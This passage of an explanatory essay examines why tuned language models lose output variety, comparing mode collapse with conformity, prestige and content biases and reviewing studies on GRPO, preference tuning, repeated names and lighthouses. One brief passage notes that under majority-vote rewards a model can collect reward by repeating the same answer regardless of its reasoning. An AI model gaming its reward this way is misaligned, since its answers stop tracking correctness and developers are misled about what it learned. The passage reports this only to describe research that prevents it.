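In one simulation, a common output earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1. The formula predicted that the model would switch to preferring the rarer output when β, the strength of the penalty, fell below 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering β had this effect because the rarer output had the higher reward. Weakening the penalty therefore differs from lowering the temperature, which can never make a rarer output more likely than a more common one.

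GX-Chen and colleagues explain narrowing differently from *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026), which attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. This direction is often called mode-seeking because it penalises a model heavily for producing outputs that the target makes unlikely, but only lightly for neglecting some likely ones. GX-Chen and colleagues accept this description for models too inflexible to fit the target. A flexible model can fit several peaks with the divergence in either direction, and in their account narrowing occurs because the target often has only one peak.

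#### When equal rewards still lead to one answer

GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to produce either "1" or "2" at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several repetitions, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer. Most ended on "1", which the starting model had favoured.

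The optimum alone does not fully explain this. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds, which might have been very uneven, but they should not have made different runs end on different answers, so something in the training process must have mattered too. It may have been chance, because each update depends on a limited sample of the model's own answers, much as drift depends on who happens to copy whom.

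To preserve variety, the researchers raised the reward for acceptable answers that were unlikely under the starting model, by just enough to offset their lower probability. Many runs then produced "1" and "2" about equally often. For the three drink words, the target under this method would be one third each rather than their frequencies in the corpus.

#### Whether training magnifies early leads

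Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the training process does favour outputs that are already common. Their main result is for a model that maximises average reward by following the gradient, with no sampling noise. If p_i is the current probability of output i, and a_i is its reward minus the current average reward, the odds between two outputs change according to

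d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Training scales the update to each output by that output's current probability. When two equally good outputs both earn above-average rewards, the more common one therefore gains probability faster, which speeds up its growth further.

Suppose a model gives "soda", "pop" and "coke" probabilities of 25%, 15% and 10%, and produces invalid answers the other half of the time. Each word earns a reward of 1 and an invalid answer earns 0. Solving the equation for this case shows that when invalid answers have fallen to 1%, "soda" has about 78%, "pop" 14% and "coke" 7%. The most common word has increased its lead even though all three earned the same reward. The result looks conformist, but no single exponent describes it. The odds of "soda" against "pop" have been raised to a power of about 3.4, and those of "pop" against "coke" to a power of about 1.7.

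Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal and developers add a KL penalty. Their equation implies a narrower claim. If every output earns the same reward, each a_i is zero and nothing changes, so collapse requires some outputs to earn lower rewards than others. A KL penalty also pulls the model back towards its starting point, more strongly the further it moves away. In the same idealised setting, this would eventually return the three words to 5:3:2. But with a weak penalty and limited training, the model could spend a long time far from that optimum, which may help to explain the runs that ended on one number.

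In one experiment, researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train a program to move through a grid with two equally rewarded end points. GRPO draws a group of attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. There were 35 routes to one end point and 7 to the other. The program found both end points early, but almost all its attempts eventually led to the one with more routes.

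Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, so that a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. This correction kept both end points in use. They also tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on puzzles with many valid answers, using a KL penalty throughout. On three types of puzzle, the model found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers after ordinary GRPO, and 44%, 90% and 61% with the correction. These results support the idea that training gives too much weight to outputs that are already common. They do not show how much variety ordinary GRPO had removed, because a bonus for rare answers could also add variety that the model lacked before tuning.

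#### Rewarding the majority directly

When developers have no correct answers to check against, they can train a model to conform to its own majority by drawing several answers from it and rewarding those that match the most common one. Suppose "soda" is the most common answer in the group and earns a reward of 1, while the other words earn nothing. With β = 0.1, the optimum raises "soda" from 50% to 99.995% and leaves the odds of "pop" against "coke" at 3 to 2. Any other word would have gained in the same way if it had started as the most common.

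As the jury argument implies, this method helps only when the model's most common answer is usually right. The model can also earn the reward more easily by giving the same answer regardless of the reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tries to prevent this collapse by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the reward acts only on the reasoning before it. The paper proves that this works under its assumptions.

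### Where prestige could enter

In preference tuning, developers can give some people more weight than others in several ways. p then becomes a weighted share of the raters, as in the formula for prestige-biased copying. Tuning raises the weighted odds to the power 1/β, so a modest difference in weight can have a large effect.

Giving some raters more weight can change which answer has the majority, but the exponent still exaggerates that majority. Suppose 90 ordinary raters prefer "soda" to "coke" by 54 to 36, while 10 experts prefer "coke" by 8 to 2. If all raters count equally, "soda" wins by 56 to 44. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the words equal probability, the tuned model would use "soda" 92% of the time. If each expert counts five times, "coke" wins by 76 to 64, and the tuned model would use "coke" 85% of the time.

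Whether giving some raters more weight counts as prestige bias depends on how developers choose those raters. Hiring raters for their degrees or job titles relies on first-order cues of prestige. Keeping the raters who did best on a test is closer to success bias, and keeping those who usually agree with the others is closer to conformity. A model trained only on the comparisons, as in the procedure Slocum and colleagues describe, has no information about who made each choice, so it cannot learn to defer to respected raters the way it might learn to trust a labelled source.

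People who write demonstrations influence the model earlier than raters do, because the model fine-tuned on their answers serves as π_ref. If expert writers have already moved the three words to 80%, 15% and 5%, and raters have no preference among them, so that rewards are equal, the KL penalty will preserve those proportions instead of the corpus's.

If developers instead give raters or an automatic judge a written principle, such as "prefer the word that readers in the user's region would recognise", the reward depends on whether an answer satisfies that principle, so tuning acts as a content bias. Prestige matters in deciding whose principles to use, as it does in choosing the reference texts for a quality filter.

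The remaining route is a teacher model that supplies the ratings instead of people, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, one of the four additional datasets that *Verbalized Sampling* examined. Developers presumably choose a teacher because it performs well, which is closer to success bias than to prestige bias. A single teacher also resembles the case that Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues simulated, in which everybody copied the same few individuals. With no other raters to outvote it, any quirk in the teacher's judgement affects every comparison.

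In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 preferred the answer that base models found more likely in 58% to 60% of pairs, close to the 56% to 61% for human raters in a later version of HelpSteer. Using GPT-4 instead of human raters therefore did not remove the preference for typical text, although neither dataset controlled for answer quality. Slocum and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for their mathematics experiments. Because GPT-4 made all the judgements, those experiments can't show that preference tuning amplifies the views of a human majority.

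None of these studies isolates an effect of prestige. Isolating one would require an experiment like that of Chudek and colleagues, with the same comparisons attributed to raters of different standing. In ordinary preference tuning, changing the attribution will not change the tuned model unless developers also give the raters' comparisons different weights or include the attribution in the training data.

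## Whether mode collapse amplifies the majority

When a tuned model keeps giving the same answer, this fits conformity bias only if that answer was already the base model's most common one. Conformity never changes the order of variants, so if tuning makes a rare answer the most common, something else must have changed the probabilities. Most research on mode collapse measures how similar a model's answers are, not which ones became more common, so it can show that variety fell without showing why.

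### How much variety tuned models lose

In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Janus described mode collapse in an online essay about an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answers to open questions. Janus first blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on that model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that Kirk and colleagues later found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts.

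*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) extended the comparison to 25 models, each of which answered each open-ended question 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 could have come from one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other even when they express different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* used similarity thresholds, including 0.8, and compared its results with answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither group collected human answers, so it is unclear how much of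 this convergence is peculiar to models.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had chosen evenly among 14 names.

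None of these figures compares a tuned model with its own base model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for two model families, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the location, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap grew with size.

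### Where one family of models lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of diversity through training in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and code. For their main measure, they converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs of vectors. A score of 0 means that all the answers are equivalent.

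The models belonged to three lines: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. For the Think line, developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct line, they fine-tuned the resulting Think model further on a broader collection that included text from several GPT models. They then trained both lines with DPO and reinforcement learning. For the RL-Zero line, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

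The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Fine-tuning on the two teachers' text caused the largest drop in diversity, and it uses the same loss function as pretraining. Two teachers presumably answer a question in fewer ways than the whole web does, and a model that matches their frequencies will have a similarly narrow range of answers. This is frequency matching with a few role models, much like the simulated groups in which everybody copied the same five individuals.

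The 62% and 38% figures are harder to compare than they appear, because the Instruct line began with a model that had already lost its variety. Broader data restored a median of 40% of what the Think model had lost. This supports the idea that the number of sources matters, but the two collections also differed in format and subject. Both lines still ended up with similar variety, because DPO removed much more from the Instruct line, which had more left.

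RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. The RL-Zero models learned less, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Think scored 93%. They weren't rewarded for creative writing, and their stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better. In the Instruct line, where reinforcement learning followed the other stages, it removed a further 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

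Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which applies a conformity exponent of about 1.7 to the token probabilities, and excluded the least likely tokens. Both settings made the base model's output less varied than the distribution it had learned. In a separate check at a temperature of 1, the base model's average variety rose from 0.32 to 0.37, so the main comparison probably understates how much narrower the tuned models are than an unsharpened base model. Even that check used a top-p cutoff of 0.7, which removes many rare continuations. The tuned models might also have been more varied at a temperature of 1, and the paper does not separate the effect of their training from that of the sampling settings.

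Variety of wording often rose as variety of meaning fell. On story prompts, the base model scored 0.23 on a measure of distinct word sequences and 0.54 on variety of meaning, while the final Think model scored 0.80 and 0.20. A conformity exponent applied to every token would normally make wording more repetitive too, but the tuned models seem to have narrowed their choice of ideas instead.

### Removing wrong answers

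Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance among all of a model's answers and among only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model's programs were 0.411 apart overall, but its correct programs were only 0.123 apart. For the final Instruct model, the figures were 0.093 and 0.091. Total variety fell by 0.318 and variety among correct programs by 0.032, so about nine tenths of the loss came from writing fewer wrong programs.

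Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 57% to 64% of the loss of variety in mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. The method requires an answer key, so it can't be applied to stories or questions about values, where a loss of variety may matter most.

Choosing correct answers over incorrect ones is a content bias, but conformity can have the same effect when the most common answer is right. Karouzos and colleagues report accuracies that allow a rough test. If tuning only sharpened the base model's distribution of answers, a single answer from the tuned model should be right about as often as the most common answer among many from the base model.

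| Test | Base, single answer | Base, majority of 16 | Instruct, single answer | Think, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52% | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| MATH, algebra | 48% | 59% | 71% | 77% |
| MATH, geometry | 23% | 25% | 43% | 51% |

Sharpening alone could explain the Instruct model's accuracy on GSM8K, but not the other results, where the tuned models did much better than the base model's majority answers. On those tests, tuning must have replaced the base model's most common answer on many questions. The base model could often produce the right answer already, since at least one of its 16 attempts succeeded on 95%, 76% and 50% of the problems in the three sets. Tuning therefore promoted some minority answers because they were right, as a content bias would. Sixteen samples only estimate the true majority, but an error in that estimate is unlikely to account for gaps of 12 to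 26 percentage points.

### Favourites that may have been favourites all along

The clearest candidate for conformity is the metaphor example in *Artificial Hivemind*, where 90.2% of answers compared time to a river. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of 750 answers made the same comparison. People have long compared time to a river, so this might well be a base model's most common answer too.

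That is still a guess, because neither group sampled base models. Even if base models had the same favourite, its share alone would not identify the cause. Suppose a base model compared time to a river 30% of the time and to each of 14 other things 5% of the time. An exponent of 2.4 would raise the river's share to 84%, and so would a content bias that multiplied its odds by 12. The slope-and-shift test could tell the two apart only if the minority answers started with unequal shares.

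Time was also an unusually favourable example because, of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it produced the least varied answers within each model. The experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is better evidence for amplification because it recorded which number the starting model favoured. Most training runs settled on that number, but there were only two possible answers.

### Words that tuning made common

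In 2023 and 2024, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became more frequent in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words that ChatGPT also used more often than scientists had. These words were far more common in ChatGPT's writing than in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, which are all likely sources of training text. They also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English that Juzek and Ward checked.

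These corpora are only stand-ins for ChatGPT's training data. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) came closer to a direct test by comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. Both versions continued the same 9,853 scientific abstracts, all from 2020. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words and the base model 0.6 times, but the base figure represents only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratio means little. The increase for "underscore" is more reliable, from 4.3 to 125 per million, a factor of 29.

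Sharpening can make a rare word more common, because a word that is rare overall can still be the likeliest choice in a few contexts. But no probability can exceed 1, so a 29-fold increase requires contexts in which the base model gave "underscore" a probability below about 3.5% and yet ranked it at or near the top. That is possible where dozens of verbs would do equally well, but it seems unlikely in scientific prose, where "show" and "suggest" fit most of the sentences that "underscore" does. The tuned model also wrote different sentences, so the word counts alone can't show whether sharpening explains the increase.

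Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstracts with the same content and similar length, one of which contained many more of the words that tuning had made common. After inattentive participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices went to the abstract with more of these words.

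Tuning with a small β could still magnify a preference this weak, as in the example of the two synonyms, but the effect would be spread over the several words that differed in each pair of abstracts. The model would then conform to a narrow majority of raters while moving away from the word frequencies in the corpus. Typicality bias would not explain this well, because the base model rarely used the words that raters preferred.

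The two versions of Llama also differ in instruction tuning and safety training, so preference tuning may not account for the whole increase. The earlier experiment by Juzek and Ward was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by asking four models from different developers to write a story, with no further instructions. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%.

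The researchers compared the frequencies of these words with their frequencies in contemporary novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, whose 7-billion-parameter version was one of the four models. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in tuning data | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
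| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 198 |
| fisherman | 4.2 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 62 |
| clockmaker | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 108 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |

The low frequency of "lighthouse" in the training data does not by itself rule out conformity, because when there are many variants, even the most common one can be rare. Only 3.9% of the stories in Olmo 3's tuning data contained any of the 11 words. If lighthouses had appeared in 3.9% of stories and each of 96 other settings in 1%, an exponent of about 3.4 would raise lighthouses to half of all stories.

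The changes in order are harder to reconcile with conformity. In the tuning data, "mayor" was almost three times as common as "keeper", but in the generated stories "keeper" was more than seven times as common as "mayor". "Clockmaker" also overtook "fisherman", and the frequency order of the three names was reversed. Raising the tuning frequencies to a positive power cannot change their order.

Conformity could still be the explanation, because the table counts words across all kinds of stories, while the models were responding to one vague request. Much of the tuning data consists of fan fiction and adult stories, and lighthouses are concentrated in the more generic fiction. Lighthouses might already be a base model's most common choice when given the same request, in which case tuning could have amplified that choice. Hamilton and Mimno did not rule this out, because they compared the stories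 with corpora rather than with a base model's output.

Hamilton and Mimno found that the 11 words became more common in later stages of the tuning data, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. For preference pairs, they counted only the accepted story. The higher rate could mean that raters preferred lighthouse stories, or just that the models supplying the candidates wrote a lot of them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment favours the safest stories, which would be a content bias, but they leave testing this to future work.

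### Favourites that come from a few teachers

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that model families favoured different names when asked to invent experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in 66%, while GPT models favoured "Elara Voss", which appeared in at most 23%. If every developer's models amplified the majority in human writing, they should converge on the same names, since they presumably learn from much of the same web text.

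The most common names also changed between versions. In Claude models, "Elena Vasquez" replaced "Elena Rodriguez", and by Sonnet 4.6 the share of "Vasquez" had fallen to 6%. Human naming habits can't have changed that much in a year or so. Brzozowski and Chung infer that Anthropic suppressed the name, although a change in training data could have had the same effect. They used only 30 prompts of each kind per model, so small differences between versions may be noise.

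Models from four developers all favour Elias and lighthouses, which points to a common cause, such as similar raters or models trained on one another's output. Drift would not produce these shared favourites, though it might explain why the most common full name differs between model families. Some name has to become the most common, and if every full name is rare, that one will be rare too. Brzozowski and Chung describe an example from earlier work of models picking up a name from another model's output. Claude Sonnet had written training data on five unrelated subjects and put "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in all of them, and researchers could then recover her name from the models fine-tuned on that data.

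Springer and colleagues offer more systematic evidence that narrow tuning data causes the loss of variety. In their experiments, models that fitted the tuning data more closely wrote less varied text, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. But Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on large surveys of people brought models close to human levels of variety. Both studies used the same loss function, which suggests that their results differed because of the variety of the examples.

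To test a remedy, Springer and colleagues added short descriptions of the subject and content to pretraining documents, so that a model learned to choose a description before writing the text. During fine-tuning, they kept the descriptions but excluded them from the loss. The model therefore learned how to write a response without learning which subjects the tuning examples favoured. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the tuned and base versions of a 2.5-billion-parameter model. Most of the lost variety in this setting seems to have come from copying the examples' choice of subject.

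In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can overrule a model's starting preference. They used everyday dilemmas on which cultural values such as individualism and collectivism differ, and trained copies of the same model towards opposite sides. Each copy adopted the side it was trained on as its default, even where the starting model had leaned the other way. Amplifying the starting majority could therefore explain the default of at most one copy in each pair. The result held for supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and carried over to new topics.

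This experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but training for commercial models mixes many aims, so it doesn't show what usually happens in them. As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, which measurements of default answers miss. They often could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested value, although further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability.

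### Banning the favourite

Mozo Quesada and colleagues listed a model's most frequent names in the prompt and forbade them. The models then concentrated on new names. Conformity would have this effect, since removing the most common variant lets the next most common one dominate. With an exponent of 10, banning "soda" from the soft-drink town would leave "pop" with 98% of the remaining speakers.

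But the replacements do not look like the next most popular human names. The ban more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registers, so models often turned to names that few people, if any, have. A model that amplified human naming habits should have fallen back on ordinary names. Banning names may encourage models to invent them, though, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A different prompt worked much better. The models first wrote a story with placeholders for the characters' names, then proposed several sets of names with a probability for each, and a program drew one set at random. This reduced repeated names by 89% on average without retraining, so the models could still produce the other names.

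### Losing variants over repeated training

In a chain of models, by contrast, a rare name that one model fails to write is missing from the next model's training text. This could happen outside the laboratory too. Brzozowski and Chung report that "Elara Voss", a name with no known use before language models, now appears in more than 62 books on Amazon. Later models may learn it from the web as if people had made it popular.

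After ten generations in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept only 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The share of regular forms in a fixed set of English verbs also rose from 62% to 87%. Drift alone cannot explain this increase, because drift leaves the expected share unchanged and all five repetitions ended between 85% and 89%.

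Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 explains part of the increase. When Guo and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, regular forms still reached 81%, so about three quarters of the increase remained. Some of the remainder could come from the default top-p cutoff of 0.95, if they still used it at the higher temperature. Conformity does not account for every change, however. By the third generation, the models had begun to write "wringed" instead of "wrung", although "wrung" is the usual form in human writing. A learner that copied the majority form of each verb would have kept "wrung". The models seem to have extended a pattern that is common across verbs to a rare verb, which is closer to a content bias for regular forms than to conformity.

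The researchers also varied how much of each generation's text the next model received. Keeping a random 70% gave almost the same results as keeping everything, as expected with 35,000 passages remaining. Keeping the 70% that another model scored highest for clear and consistent content preserved far more variation. Regular forms rose only to 71%, and the variety of constructions ended at 4.28 bits of entropy, compared with 3.14 without a filter. Raising the temperature to 1 without a filter preserved less, at 3.52 bits. Each generation also began with a fresh copy of a model pretrained on human text, so lost forms could reappear. A chain without these fresh copies would probably lose forms faster.
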